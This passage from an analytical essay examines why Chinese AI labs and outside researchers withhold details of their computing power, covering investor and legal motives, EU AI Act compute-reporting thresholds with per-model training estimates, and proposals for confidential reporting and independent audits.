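Investors give labs reasons both to disclose and to withhold information about their computing power. A low training cost makes a company look efficient, and DeepSeek's figures for V3 and R1 greatly improved its reputation. Disclosing a chip fleet worth a billion dollars would spoil that impression. A company raising money may prefer to stress its shortage of chips, as Liang apparently did.

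This explanation can't fully account for the silence, since a lab can tell investors privately what it withholds from the public. It also overlaps with the legal explanation. Investors care about the Entity List because designation can shrink the pool of buyers for a company's shares, as it did for Zhipu. When Moonshot disputes documents that describe it renting banned Nvidia servers, it could be protecting its chip supply, its next funding round or both.

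These comparisons suggest that labs withhold different details for different reasons. Legal risk, perhaps reinforced by pressure from Beijing, best explains why DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped naming the training chip. Trade secrecy is enough to explain why labs don't publish the total size of their fleets, though legal risk must make them even less willing to do so. If the United States dropped its controls, labs might well start naming Blackwells again, but they probably still wouldn't say how many they had.

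### Why researchers withhold data too

Outsiders also withhold some of what they know about Chinese hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* leaves out its method for finding Chinese clusters and any details that would identify individual systems. The researchers removed this information to protect their sources, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later been censored or replaced with malware. They didn't mention protecting Chinese companies from US enforcement as a reason.

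This precaution is sensible, but it makes the Chinese part of the data harder to check. The researchers offered to share their method with people who asked by email, and two Chinese-speaking analysts did much of the searching. Readers who have only the published version must trust that the team identified the clusters correctly and didn't count any twice. The researchers estimate that the clusters they found in China totaled 110,000 H100e in March 2025. They also estimate that they found only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

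Publishing sources can also make future estimates less accurate. A procurement notice or a local government's web page may be available only because nobody in authority has noticed it. If a widely read report cites the page, its owner may take it down, and analysts lose that source in later years. The vanished websites don't show who removed them or why, but their removal suggests that the labs aren't the only ones in China who dislike this kind of attention. Public evidence may therefore become scarcer even if the labs disclose as much as they do now.

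### Duties to disclose

The EU's AI Act gives labs a reason to be more open, at least with regulators. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources they used for training, such as the number of operations, and how long training took. Developers must show regulators this documentation on request, and regulators must keep it confidential.

Developers that release a model and its weights under a free and open licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. The biggest Chinese models are close to this threshold by the simple formula.

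| Model | Estimated pre-training operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | A third of it |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3% below |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About level |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above |

The Act counts all training computation, but the formula leaves some of it out. Post-training alone could easily take V4-Pro over the threshold. Labs with customers in Europe therefore have a reason to know their totals precisely and may have to report them. MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue outside China, has more to lose from ignoring the Act than a company that sells only in China.

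Even full compliance would leave out the most sensitive facts: what kind of chips a lab used, where they were and who owned them. A regulator who knew that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and, say, 75 days to train could calculate the cluster's average speed. At 35% utilisation, either about 4,300 H800s or about 1,900 B200s would reach that speed. These omissions make the duty easier for a Chinese lab to accept and less useful to anyone trying to count its chips.

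Academic publishing may have a similar effect on a smaller scale. DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost only when Nature published the peer-reviewed paper. Reviewers can insist on details that a lab would leave out of its own report, but the lab can avoid this requirement by not submitting to a journal.

### Would confidential reporting help?

Confidential reports could make disclosure less commercially harmful, since rivals would not see them. Their effect on legal risk would depend on who received them. A Chinese lab has no reason to send BIS a list of its chips, however well BIS protects it, because BIS could use it to cut the lab off from its suppliers. China's Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

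Cloud providers are a more realistic source. They are easier for the US government to reach, and many want to keep buying American chips. ChinaTalk suggests finding ways to give officials customer data without violating privacy or exposing providers to excessive liability. Limiting liability is especially important because a provider that discovers it has rented too many chips to a Chinese company will hesitate to say so if its report could be used to prosecute it. Some protection for prompt and honest reports would help, although overly broad protection would also shield careless providers.

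Labs might accept a system that kept the details from governments. An independent auditor could inspect each lab's records and publish only a range, such as 20,000 to 40,000 H100e, without naming chips, sites or suppliers. That range would be narrower than most current estimates. A lab could reach it with H20s, Ascends, rented Blackwells or a mixture, so publishing it would give BIS little to act on.

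A lab that depended heavily on smuggled chips would still refuse an audit, because the auditor would have to see them. Labs with legally obtained chips would have more reason to take part, but they would gain little unless customers or investors rewarded them for it. They would also have to trust that the auditor could resist a US subpoena or an order from Beijing. Nobody appears to have persuaded a Chinese lab to try such a system.
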